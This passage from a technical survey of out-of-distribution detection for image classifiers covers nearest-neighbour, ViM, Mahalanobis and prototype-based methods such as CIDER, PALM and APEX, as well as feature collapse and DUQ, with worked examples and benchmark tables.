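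The nearest-neighbour score can work less well in high dimensions than in the two-dimensional example. Suppose the features have 1,000 dimensions, each cluster is Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction, and the cluster means are 10 apart. The squared distance between two members of the same cluster averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 89. If OOD inputs are centred halfway between the clusters and have the same variance, their squared distance to a member of either cluster averages 2,025, which is only about 1% more.

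Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024) illustrate the same problem in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* with 50,000 points spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. In two dimensions, a square with sides of 0.014 would hold 10 of the points on average. In 2,048 dimensions, a cube needs sides of 0.9958 to hold as many, so a point's neighbourhood spans nearly the full range of every dimension.

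They also derive a limit on how much the density estimate can understate the true density gap between ID and OOD regions. The limit grows with (k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2), where m is the number of features. For k = 10 and N = 50,000, the first term is 0.014 with two features and 0.996 with 2,048. The limit describes a worst case, and real features don't fill their space evenly. Extra dimensions can also help if OOD inputs differ from ID inputs along many of them.

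Their remedy, Subspace Nearest Neighbor, changes how the network is trained. An ordinary classifier computes a class's logit by multiplying each feature by the class's weight for that feature and adding up the products. Subspace Nearest Neighbor adds up only the s largest products for each class. If the products are 3, 2, 0.5 and −1 and s is 2, for example, the logit is 5 instead of 4.5. Each prediction therefore depends on a small set of features, which can differ between classes and between images. Training is otherwise unchanged.

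At test time, the detector measures the ordinary k-th neighbour distance over all the features of the retrained network. The name is slightly misleading, since the subspaces are used only during training, to shape the features.

On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, mean FPR95 over six OOD sets fell from 47.2% to 31.3%, and AUROC rose from 85.3% to 90.8%. Classification accuracy rose from 75.1% to 75.6%. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as near-OOD, FPR95 fell from 58.3% to 50.1%.

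Ghosal and colleagues got the best results when each logit used a quarter of the features. Using only 5% made detection worse, presumably because too much information was lost. Choosing the features at random gave an FPR95 of 42.2%, and choosing the least relevant ones gave 64.0%, so it matters which features are used as well as how many. The retrained features helped Mahalanobis distance much less on CIFAR-100, where its FPR95 fell only from 56.9% to 55.1%. All these gains require retraining the network.

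### The part outside the main subspace

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes that ID features lie mostly in a limited number of directions, so a large component outside them suggests that the input is unfamiliar. It combines this component with the class scores by adding an artificial class, a method called virtual-logit matching.

1. Move the origin of the feature space to the point o where the network's logits are all zero, or as close to zero as possible.
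2. Find the D perpendicular directions along which the training vectors, measured from o, have the largest average squared coordinates. These span the principal subspace.
3. Remove from z − o everything that lies inside this subspace. The length of what remains is the residual, ρ(z).
4. Multiply the residual by a constant α to get a virtual logit. Set α to the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual, so that the virtual logit has the same scale as the real ones.
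5. Add the virtual logit to the list of class logits and apply the softmax. The probability of the virtual class is the OOD score.

With class logits l_c, the score is

ViM(z) = exp(αρ(z)) / [exp(αρ(z)) + Σ exp(l_c)].

It ranks inputs in the same order as αρ(z) plus the energy score, so weak evidence for every class or an unusual feature vector can raise it. For the first cat image in the softmax example, with logits of 10, 6 and 5, suppose that α is 5 and the residual is 2. The virtual logit is then 10 and the score is 0.49. The score would be 0.993 for an image with the same residual but logits of 5, 1 and 0, or for one with the original logits but a residual of 3.

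Wang and colleagues tested the score on BiT, a large ResNet trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-O is a set of 2,000 images that other researchers selected because detectors mistake them for familiar ones. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.1 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 63.6 | 78.5 |
| Residual alone | 97.7 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
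| Mahalanobis distance | 97.3 | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.4 | 86.6 |
| ViM | 98.9 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 83.9 | 90.9 |

The residual score works very well on photographs of patterns (Textures) but poorly on plants (iNaturalist), while the energy score works better on plants than on patterns. ViM combines the two and beats both on every dataset. However, it ranked only third among nine detectors on iNaturalist, where the average residual was 4.65, compared with 8.16 on Textures. ViM gains least when the OOD inputs lie close to the principal subspace.

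The advantage also depends on the network. On a vision transformer, ViM's mean AUROC was 96.2%, barely above the 96.0% of Mahalanobis distance. On DeiT, another transformer, ViM had the best AUROC, but its FPR95 of 70.0% was worse than the 66.4% of maximum softmax probability.

A flat subspace can't represent a gap between clusters any better than a mean can. In the two-cluster example, with o at (0, 0) and D = 1, the principal subspace is the diagonal line through (5, 5). The OOD input at (5, 5) lies on this line, so its residual is zero, while the class members have residuals from 3.5 to 4.9.

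The result also depends on D. If D is too small, the residual includes ordinary differences between known classes. If D is too large, few directions remain for detecting anything unusual, and when D equals the number of features, the residual is always zero. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 directions for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for the rest, which would make the residual zero on a ResNet with 512 features. For networks with fewer features than classes, they suggest setting D between one third and two thirds of the number of features. Performance on the two networks they tested hardly changed over a wide range of D, but other backbones may be more sensitive, since the most informative directions vary widely between backbones.

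### Storage and computation

Suppose the training set has one million images in 1,000 classes, and each feature vector has 1,024 four-byte entries. The table shows what each detector must store and roughly how many multiplications it needs to score one input, not counting the network.

| Detector | Memory | Multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to 1,000 class means | 4.1 MB | 1 million |
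| Mahalanobis distance, tied covariance | 8.3 MB | 2 million |
| ViM with D = 512 | 2.1 MB | 0.5 million |
| Nearest neighbours, all vectors | 4.1 GB | 1 billion |
| Nearest neighbours, random 1% | 41 MB | 10 million |

A full nearest-neighbour search therefore needs about 500 times as much memory and computation as Mahalanobis distance. This may not matter on a server. Using the whole ImageNet training set and a fast search library, Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.0 for the network with a simple logit score. Storing only 1% of the vectors reduced the time to 7.0 milliseconds. A small device may not have enough memory for the 4 GB of vectors that the full search requires.

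### Which detectors do best

Sun and colleagues reported that nearest neighbours beat Mahalanobis distance. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, mean FPR95 over four OOD sets was 54.7% for nearest neighbours, 58.4% for energy and 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance. The lead over energy came entirely from Textures, where nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 10.9% and energy 53.7%. Energy was better on the other three sets, which contain plants and scenes.

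The Mahalanobis result also looks unusually bad, with an AUROC of 55.5%. Wang and colleagues got a similar 56% on BiT when they included earlier layers, but 86.6% with the last hidden layer alone. Sun and colleagues' baseline may have scored poorly because it also included earlier layers.

In later comparisons on ImageNet, nearest neighbours performed worse than Mahalanobis distance. The table shows mean FPR95 in percent for Müller and Hein's 44 networks and for the 12 transformers that Janiak and colleagues tested in 2026. Both studies used the same five OOD sets. NNGuide combines similarity to nearest neighbours with the energy score.

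| Detector | 44 networks, five sets | 44 networks, NINCO only | 12 transformers, five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7 | 58.9 | 52.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9 | 61.5 | 40.1 |
| NNGuide | 44.8 | 55.1 | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5 | 53.8 | 37.2 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 54.9 | 38.2 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 42.9 | 36.0 |

In both studies, Mahalanobis++ ranked first and nearest neighbours last among the feature-based detectors in the table. On NINCO, nearest neighbours did even worse than softmax confidence. Mahalanobis++ beat nearest neighbours on all 44 networks and all 12 transformers.

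The ranking of the middle methods is less certain. In the 2025 study, ViM beats Mahalanobis distance by 0.6 points, but by only about 0.1 without the contrastively trained ResNet50 on which Mahalanobis distance almost completely failed. In the 2026 study, Mahalanobis distance leads ViM by one point. On Müller and Hein's eight CIFAR-100 networks, nearest neighbours (50.9%) narrowly beat ViM (51.3%) and Mahalanobis distance (52.5%), though Mahalanobis++ again came first.

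The gap between nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance varies greatly between networks too. In the 2026 study it averages 2.9 points across all twelve networks, but 1.4 points without the two augreg transformers. On the ResNet50 where Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 95.5%, nearest neighbours had 47.0%.

### What should guide the choice

For a large pretrained image classifier with labelled training data, Mahalanobis++ is the best starting point, unless the lengths of the feature vectors already match the Gaussian model's predictions. In that case, plain Mahalanobis distance may do better, and ViM is also worth testing. ViM had a lower FPR95 than Mahalanobis++ on 7 of the 44 networks, including the two large-pretraining augreg models on which normalisation worsened detection.

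Nearest-neighbour scoring makes more sense when there are no class labels, or when classes contain distinct subgroups that a mean would hide. Even the smallest subgroup then needs more than k stored examples, which limits how many training vectors one can remove. Cosine prototypes suit classes with only a handful of examples each, where a covariance estimate would be mostly noise.

The choice of score also depends on the expected OOD inputs. A residual can catch strange textures very well and still miss an unfamiliar plant. A developer who can collect some realistic OOD examples should compare a few scores on them and keep other examples for the final test. Comparing backbones is also worthwhile, because the mean FPR95 of Mahalanobis++ ranged from 17.7% to 52.5% across the 44 networks, far more than the detectors' averages differed from each other.

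## Training classes into compact, well-separated groups

The detectors described so far use the network's feature space without changing it. Another approach is to train the network to place each class in a tight group, with empty space between the groups, so that distances become more informative.

Ordinary training doesn't aim for compact, well-separated groups. Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. Suppose a network has two features and two classes, and the logits are z₁ and −z₁, where z₁ is the first feature. A training image of the first class at (5, 0) has a loss of about 0.00005. An image at (5, 20) has the same loss, because the second feature doesn't affect either logit, and an image at (50, 0) has an even lower one. The class can therefore stretch a long way along both features without penalty,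 as long as it stays on the correct side of the boundary. An OOD input at (20, 10) could land in the middle of it.

### Supervised contrastive learning and SSD+

Contrastive learning trains a network by comparing images with each other. Its original form needs no labels. The network receives two altered copies of each image, such as different crops, and learns to give them similar feature vectors while pushing apart the vectors of different images, even if both images show dogs. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) added class labels so that the network learns similar vectors for all images of a class, which gives tighter clusters.

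During training, a small extra network called a projection head turns each feature vector into a shorter one, typically with 128 entries, and divides it by its length. The results are hyperspherical features, which all lie on a sphere of radius one. For an image a, let P(a) be the other images of its class in the current batch, and let A(a) be all the other images in the batch. The loss for a, as *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) writes it, is

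L(a) = −(1/|P(a)|) Σ_{p in P(a)} log [exp(s(a, p)) / Σ_{j in A(a)} exp(s(a, j))].

Here s is the similarity of two vectors, usually their cosine divided by a constant τ called the temperature. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch contains one image of the same class, with a cosine of 0.9, and two images of other classes, with cosines of 0.5 and 0. The fraction is e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁵ + 1) = 0.98, so the loss is 0.018. If the cosine of 0.5 rises to 0.8, the loss increases to 0.31. So at a low temperature, the loss depends mainly on the images that are easiest to confuse.

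*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) combined contrastive training with Mahalanobis distance. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the version without labels groups the feature vectors by k-means clustering after training, fits a mean and a covariance to each cluster, and scores an input by its squared distance to the nearest cluster. Sehwag and colleagues treated all of CIFAR-10 as a single cluster and got an FPR95 of 2.1% on house numbers, but 50.8% on the near-OOD images of CIFAR-100. SSD+, the version with labels, uses the supervised contrastive loss.

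### CIDER's two losses

Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argued that supervised contrastive training still leaves the classes too close together. Their method, CIDER, gives each class a prototype μ_c of length one. One loss pulls images towards their class's prototype, and another pushes the prototypes apart.

CIDER models the hyperspherical features of each class with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which resembles a round Gaussian wrapped onto a sphere. Its density is

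p(z) = Z(κ) exp(κ μ_cᵀz),

where κ controls how tightly the class gathers around its prototype and Z(κ) makes the total probability one. Both vectors have length one, so μ_cᵀz is the cosine of the angle between them. When κ is 0, the vectors spread evenly over the sphere. When κ is 10, the density 60° away from the prototype is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of its peak.

All classes share the same κ, so Z(κ) cancels in Bayes' rule, just as the shared constant did for Gaussian classes with a tied covariance. If the classes are equally common, the class probabilities are a softmax over the cosines divided by τ = 1/κ. The compactness loss is minus the average log probability of the correct class c(i) over the N training images:

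L_comp = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(zᵢᵀμ_c(i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(zᵢᵀμ_j/τ)].

This is a cross-entropy loss with the prototypes as class weights. But the vectors all have length one, so the network can reduce the loss only by turning them towards the right prototype and away from the others, not by making them longer.

The dispersion loss compares the C prototypes with each other:

L_dis = (1/C) Σᵢ log [(1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(μᵢᵀμ_j/τ)].

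It falls as the angles between prototypes grow. Ming and colleagues minimise L_dis + 2L_comp with τ = 0.1.

### Three classes on a circle

A two-dimensional feature vector of length one is a point on a circle, so its angle describes it completely. Suppose three classes have prototypes at 0°, 60° and 120°, and each class has one training image, at 20°, 80° and 100° respectively. Each image is 20° from its own prototype.

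The first image has cosines of 0.940, 0.766 and −0.174 with the three prototypes. Dividing these by 0.1 and applying the softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.85, so the loss for this image is 0.162. The other two images have almost the same loss.

For the dispersion loss, the first and third prototypes each have cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 with the other two, which gives log[(e⁵ + e⁻⁵)/2] = 4.31 for each. The middle prototype has a cosine of 0.5 with both neighbours, which gives 5. The average of the three values is 4.54.

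Now suppose training moves the prototypes to 0°, 120° and 240° and the images to 20°, 140° and 260°. The cosine between any two prototypes is then −0.5, so the dispersion loss falls to −5.

| | Prototypes 60° apart | Prototypes 120° apart |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness loss | 0.162 | 0.00001 |
| Dispersion loss | 4.54 | −5.00 |
| Total, L_dis + 2L_comp | 4.86 | −5.00 |
| Angle from an ID image to its prototype | 20° | 20° |
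| Angle from an OOD input midway between the first two prototypes to either one | 30° | 60° |

A nearest-prototype classifier labels all three images correctly in both arrangements. Detection improves because the OOD input is now 40° farther from its nearest prototype than the ID images are from theirs, instead of 10°.

The example also shows a limit of the compactness loss. In the second arrangement, the loss is already almost zero, so moving the images closer to their prototypes would hardly reduce it. Once the classes are far apart, training with this loss does little to make each class more compact.

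The argument for dispersion assumes that OOD inputs fall between the known classes. Ming and colleagues give the example of a fox whose features lie between those of cats and dogs. If the fox's features instead lie among those of dogs, moving the cats' features further away doesn't help detect it.

### Updating the prototypes and scoring inputs

Recomputing every class mean throughout training would be slow, so CIDER uses a moving average. When an image of class c with vector z arrives, the update is

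μ_c ← normalise(αμ_c + (1 − α)z).

If a prototype is at 0° and the image is at 20°, the prototype moves by about 1° when α = 0.95 and by 10° when α = 0.5. Ming and colleagues found that 0.95 worked well for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. Learning the prototypes by gradient descent instead of updating them this way raised FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by about five points.

At test time CIDER ignores the prototypes and uses the nearest-neighbour score, with k = 100 for CIFAR-10 and k = 300 for CIFAR-100.

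### What CIDER improved

Ming and colleagues measured the angles that each training loss produced on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show how much farther OOD images were from their nearest prototype than ID images were.

| Training loss | Between prototypes | From image to its prototype | Extra angle, CIFAR-100 images | Extra angle, mean of five OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 7.1° | 12.0° |
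| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 23.9° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 31.4° | 42.5° |

Compared with supervised contrastive training, CIDER moved the prototypes 12° farther apart but tightened the classes by less than 1°, which fits the example on the circle. Ten prototypes spread as evenly as possible would be 96.4° apart, and CIDER came fairly close to that maximum.

Their main detection test used a ResNet-34 and CIFAR-100. All five OOD sets, including the scene collections LSUN and iSUN, are far-OOD. The table shows FPR95 in percent.

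| Training and score | House numbers | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, energy | 66.9 | 81.4 | 59.8 | 66.5 | 79.0 | 70.7 |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 87.1 | 84.6 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 61.7 | 80.2 |
| Supervised contrastive, Mahalanobis (SSD+) | 31.2 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| Supervised contrastive, nearest neighbours | 39.2 | 80.7 | 49.0 | 75.0 | 57.2 | 60.2 |
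| CIDER, nearest neighbours | 23.1 | 79.6 | 16.2 | 71.7 | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| CIDER, Mahalanobis | 16.7 | 80.3 | 11.1 | 73.8 | 40.1 | 44.4 |

With the nearest-neighbour score, CIDER lowered mean FPR95 by 13.3 points compared with supervised contrastive training. About half of this reduction came from LSUN, and there was almost no gain on Places365. Mean AUROC rose by only 1.5 points, from 86.1% to 87.7%. Mahalanobis distance worked slightly better on Ming and colleagues' features, even though they presented CIDER's not needing the Gaussian assumption as an advantage.

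The comparison with cross-entropy is less controlled because the cross-entropy networks trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and the contrastive networks for 500. Classification accuracy was similar, at 74.6% for cross-entropy and 75.4% for CIDER.

Training with the compactness loss alone gave a mean AUROC of 85.7% and an accuracy of 75.2%, about the same as SSD+. With the dispersion loss alone, AUROC was 54.1% and accuracy 2.0%, because nothing tied the images to their own prototypes. Using both losses gave a mean AUROC of 87.7%. Adding the dispersion loss to the compactness loss raised AUROC on LSUN from 85.8% to 96.3% but lowered it on Places365 from 79.6% to 73.4%, below the 74.2% of softmax confidence on an ordinary network.

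CIDER's mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 was 13.0%, compared with 14.6% for SSD+ and 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance on a cross-entropy network. CIDER's results had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across training runs, so its 1.6-point lead over SSD+ is weak evidence that it is the better method.

### Several prototypes per class

Training with one prototype per class pulls all images of a class into one group, even if the class has distinct subgroups, such as side views and faces of an animal. In *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024) found that some CIFAR-100 images remained far from CIDER's prototypes, with cosine similarities close to zero. Their method, PALM, gives each class six prototypes and assigns each image to several of them with different weights.

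1. Compute the cosine between every image and every prototype of the class.
2. Divide the cosines by 0.05 and exponentiate them to get positive weights. Then alternately rescale the weights so that every image has the same total weight and every prototype receives the same total. This keeps one prototype from attracting all the images.
3. Keep the five largest weights of each image and set the sixth to zero.
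4. Move each prototype slightly towards the weighted sum of its images, and rescale it to length one.

The main loss is like CIDER's compactness loss, with the single term for each class replaced by a weighted sum over its prototypes:

−log [Σ_k w_k exp(p_kᵀz/τ) / the same sum over the prototypes of all classes].

Here p_k are the prototypes of the image's own class and w_k its weights. An image can now have a low loss if it lies close to one suitable prototype, so side views and faces can stay apart. A second loss pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. This partly works against the separation into subgroups, but adding the second loss lowered mean FPR95 from 33.8% to 28.0%.

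Lu and colleagues used CIDER's backbones and far-OOD sets, and scored inputs by Mahalanobis distance on the features before the projection head. On CIFAR-100, PALM had a mean FPR95 of 28.0%, compared with 40.9% for their own run of CIDER and 32.0% for NPOS, a method that generates artificial outliers during training. PALM's AUROC was 93.8%, compared with 89.3% for CIDER. When they repeated PALM's training three times, its FPR95 averaged 31.3% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so its advantage over CIDER looks reliable, but its advantage over NPOS could be due to chance.

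PALM performed worst with one prototype per class and improved with more. It also worked better with weighted assignments than with a single prototype for each image. But on CIFAR-10 its FPR95 was 15.0%, worse than CIDER's 13.0%.

### Weak results on near-OOD images

Most of these gains are on far-OOD images. Lu and colleagues also tested PALM on the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of the *OpenOOD* benchmark. The table shows AUROC in percent.

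| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| CIDER | 90.7 | 94.7 | 73.1 | 80.5 |
| PALM | 93.0 | 98.1 | 76.9 | 93.0 |

PALM did best in three of the four columns. But with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, both specially trained methods did worse than plain softmax confidence on near-OOD images, CIDER by seven points. CIDER also did worse than nearest neighbours on the far-OOD sets, so its large lead in the original paper didn't carry over to this benchmark.

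In a second near-OOD test, PALM's mean FPR95 over four sets was 64.4%, compared with 77.9% for CIDER. The largest part of this gain came from one set of resized ImageNet images, where PALM had an FPR95 of 27.0% and CIDER 56.9%. On CIFAR-10, the standard near-OOD set for CIFAR-100, PALM did worse than CIDER, with an FPR95 of 87.3% compared with 84.9%.

Near-OOD images may fall inside a known class's group, and more space between groups doesn't help detect them there. Making classes compact may also remove details that would distinguish a new class from a known one.

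Results on larger images are also mixed. Ming and colleagues fine-tuned the last part of a pretrained ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and found that CIDER beat supervised contrastive training when both used the nearest-neighbour score. Lu and colleagues did the same fine-tuning with a ResNet-50. SSD+ had the lowest mean FPR95, at 32.4%, followed by PALM at 33.2% and CIDER at 37.5%. PALM had the best AUROC, at 94.1%, compared with 92.6% for SSD+.

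### Adapting the number of prototypes

In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) see two remaining problems with fixed prototypes. PALM gives every class six prototypes, although a class of apples probably needs fewer than a class of lions photographed alone and in groups. PALM's score also doesn't use what training revealed about the quality of each prototype.

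They retrained PALM on CIFAR-100 and looked for collisions, meaning pairs of prototypes from different classes with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (an angle of less than about 8°). Of the 600 prototypes, 55 collided, mostly between similar classes such as leopard and tiger, rose and tulip, or bus and train.

Their method, APEX, chooses the number of prototypes for each class before training. It takes feature vectors from the pretrained network DINOv2 and fits mixtures of different numbers of Gaussians to each class. It then picks the number that minimises the Bayesian information criterion,

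(number of parameters) × ln n − 2 ln L,

where n is the number of images in the class and L is the likelihood of the fitted mixture. A second Gaussian always improves the fit, but it also adds parameters. With a single feature and 500 images, it adds three parameters and a penalty of 3 × ln 500 = 18.6, so it is only worthwhile if ln L rises by more than 9.3.

Training then proceeds much as in PALM. The adaptive numbers removed all collisions by the chosen definition, but the closest pair of prototypes from different classes was still only about 9° apart. Mean FPR95 on the five far-OOD sets fell from 33.4% for the retrained PALM to 30.1%.

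Peng and colleagues attribute this gain to matching the number of prototypes to each class's complexity, but their control experiment only weakly supports this. When they shuffled the chosen numbers among the classes, so that most classes got the wrong number, FPR95 was 30.8%. Most of the improvement therefore remained without the matching. Correct matching lowered FPR95 by only another 0.7 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs.

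To use prototype quality in the score, APEX divides the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class by a confidence factor:

s(z) = min over c of D_c²(z) / (1 + 0.5 Conf(c)).

Conf(c) is high if the class's prototypes lie close to the images assigned to them and far from the prototypes of other classes. An input near such a class gets a lower score and so looks more familiar. Adjusting the score this way reduced FPR95 from 30.1% to 29.3%, again less than the variation between runs.

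The new score helped CIDER more, lowering its FPR95 from 47.0% to 43.4%. But it also replaced CIDER's nearest-neighbour score with one based on Mahalanobis distance. Ming and colleagues had already found that this switch alone improved CIDER by 2.5 points, so the confidence factor may account for only about one point.

The lead over PALM is also uncertain. The full method's 29.3% is better than the 33.4% that Peng and colleagues measured for PALM, but worse than the 28.0% in PALM's original paper. It is also within the variation of PALM's three-run average of 31.3%. On near-OOD images, APEX's mean AUROC was 81.0%, compared with 79.8% for the retrained PALM and 81.8% in PALM's original paper. APEX had the best mean FPR95 in the ImageNet-100 comparison, at 32.4%, but that comparison left out SSD+, which had scored practically the same in Lu and colleagues' tests.

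### Matching the score to the training

A network trained on feature directions needs a score that also uses directions. Contrastive training divides each projected vector by its length before comparing it with others. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so they produce the same loss. The lengths can therefore vary freely, and plain Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to them.

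One example is the contrastively trained ResNet50 on which Mahalanobis distance failed in Müller and Hein's tests. The table shows the mean FPR95, in percent, over the same five OOD sets for this model and their ordinary ResNet50.

| Score | Ordinary ResNet50 | Contrastively trained ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 72.0 | 54.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 67.8 | 47.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 49.5 | 95.5 |
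| Mahalanobis++ | 52.0 | 44.5 |
| RMD | 62.5 | 90.2 |
| RMD, normalised | 70.4 | 63.7 |

An FPR95 of 95.5% is no better than guessing, because a random score that accepts 95% of ID inputs would also accept 95% of OOD inputs. Normalising the features reduced the FPR95 to 44.5%.

Nearest neighbours and softmax confidence both worked much better on the contrastively trained network than on the ordinary one, so the poor results from plain Mahalanobis distance don't show that contrastive training ruins the features. SSD+ and CIDER avoid the problem because they normalise features at test time as well as in training.

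### The costs of retraining

All these methods require training or fine-tuning the network, so anyone who has to use a finished model can't use them. Lu and colleagues timed one epoch on CIFAR-100 with a single graphics card. Cross-entropy took 12.3 seconds, supervised contrastive training 19.2, PALM 19.9 and CIDER 23.7. The number of epochs affects the total time more than these differences do. At these speeds, 500 epochs of PALM take about 2.8 hours, while the 200 epochs that they used for cross-entropy take about 40 minutes. The extra time is trivial for CIFAR-100 but not for a large network trained on millions of images.

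The results also depend heavily on the temperature. The table shows PALM's mean performance on the five far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100.

| Temperature τ | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49.7 | 87.5 |
| 0.1 | 28.0 | 93.8 |
| 0.2 | 52.9 | 84.7 |
| 0.3 | 76.8 | 75.2 |

Doubling or halving PALM's temperature raised its FPR95 by more than 20 points. At a temperature of 0.3, its FPR95 was higher than the 70.7% that the energy score got on an ordinary network. The usual value of 0.1 may not suit other data, and a developer without OOD examples would have no direct way to check.

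PALM also requires the user to choose the number of prototypes by hand. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that using the same number for all classes may not suit more complex datasets. APEX automates the choice but needs a powerful pretrained network. Anyone who has such a network could also run a detector directly on its features.

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR's small photographs. The largest ID set in the CIDER, PALM and APEX experiments was ImageNet-100, and there the researchers only fine-tuned pretrained networks. For CIDER and PALM, they trained the last block and the projection head for ten epochs. These experiments therefore don't show how much the methods would help when training a large network from scratch, or how well they would handle all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

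## Training a network to keep different inputs apart

Wide gaps between classes help only if unfamiliar inputs land in them. A network can instead give an OOD input almost the same feature vector as an ordinary training image. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues named this problem feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020).

### Feature collapse

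Suppose each input consists of two measurements, x₁ and x₂, which normally lie between −3 and 3, and the class depends only on whether x₁ is positive. A network with the single feature z = x₁ can classify as well as any other, but it maps both (1, 0) and (1, 1000) to z = 1. The second input is far outside the normal range, yet Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour and prototype methods all give it the same score as the first, because they use only z.

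Van Amersfoort and colleagues use a similar example and point out that ignoring x₂ isn't always a mistake. If x₂ is a medical measurement, the detector should probably flag an extreme value. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it. The training labels are the same in both cases, so the network can't learn from them whether x₂ matters.

*Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates feature collapse with small networks trained on two interlocking crescents of points, and notes that test accuracy alone couldn't detect it because the networks performed equally well. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a network to separate two round clouds of points in a plane. The network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, so a point from an empty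 area landed on top of one of the classes.

### Bounding distances from both sides

One way to rule out collapse is to require the network h to roughly preserve distances. The bi-Lipschitz condition states this as

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′)

for all inputs x and x′, where d is a distance between inputs and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, two inputs 10 apart must have feature vectors between 5 and 20 apart.

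The lower bound prevents collapse. The projection violates it for every positive L₁, because it maps two inputs that are 1,000 apart to the same point. The upper bound prevents tiny changes to an input from moving its features far away, which would make ordinary inputs look unfamiliar. The upper bound alone doesn't prevent collapse, since a network that gives every input the same features satisfies it.

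A network with fewer features than the image has values cannot satisfy the lower bound for all possible images. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and a common Wide ResNet turns it into 640 features. Any continuous function from 3,072 dimensions to 640 maps some different inputs to the same point. The realistic aim is therefore to approximately preserve distances among a smaller set of inputs, such as natural photographs.

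### DUQ: class centroids and a gradient penalty

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2020 method, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), replaces the softmax layer with distances to class centroids. For each class c it learns a weight matrix W_c and computes

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where e_c is the centroid, n is its number of entries and σ sets the scale. K_c is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 further away. With σ = 0.1, a typical difference of 0.1 per entry gives 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.01. DUQ predicts the class with the largest K_c and uses that value as its confidence. The values don't have to add up to one, so an input can be far from every class.

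The loss for an image is −log K_c for its own class plus −log(1 − K_j) for every other class j. With two classes, if K is 0.9 for the image's own class and 0.2 for the other, the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.8 = 0.33. The centroids are moving averages of their classes' feature vectors, much like the prototypes in CIDER.

This loss only concerns training images, so it doesn't stop other inputs from collapsing onto them. DUQ therefore adds a penalty,

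λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)².

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how quickly the sum of the K values changes with the input. The two-sided penalty discourages gradients that are too small or too large. On the interlocking crescents, a one-sided penalty against large gradients left the network confident in some regions far from the data, while the two-sided penalty made it confident only near the data.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues concede that they can't fully explain this result. The gradient points in one direction at each input, and the penalty doesn't constrain the network's sensitivity in other directions. In the projection example, the gradient could be (1, 0), which has length one, so the penalty is zero even though the network ignores x₂.

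In their main test, with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as OOD, the penalty raised AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7% and lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network had an AUROC of 90.6%, so DUQ beat it only with the penalty. A deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of separately trained networks (here five), reached 93.3%. On an easier pair, with photographs of clothing as ID and handwritten digits as OOD, the penalty made little difference. It raised AUROC from 94.8% to 95.5% at a weight of λ = 0.05 but lowered it to 93.2% at λ = 0.5.

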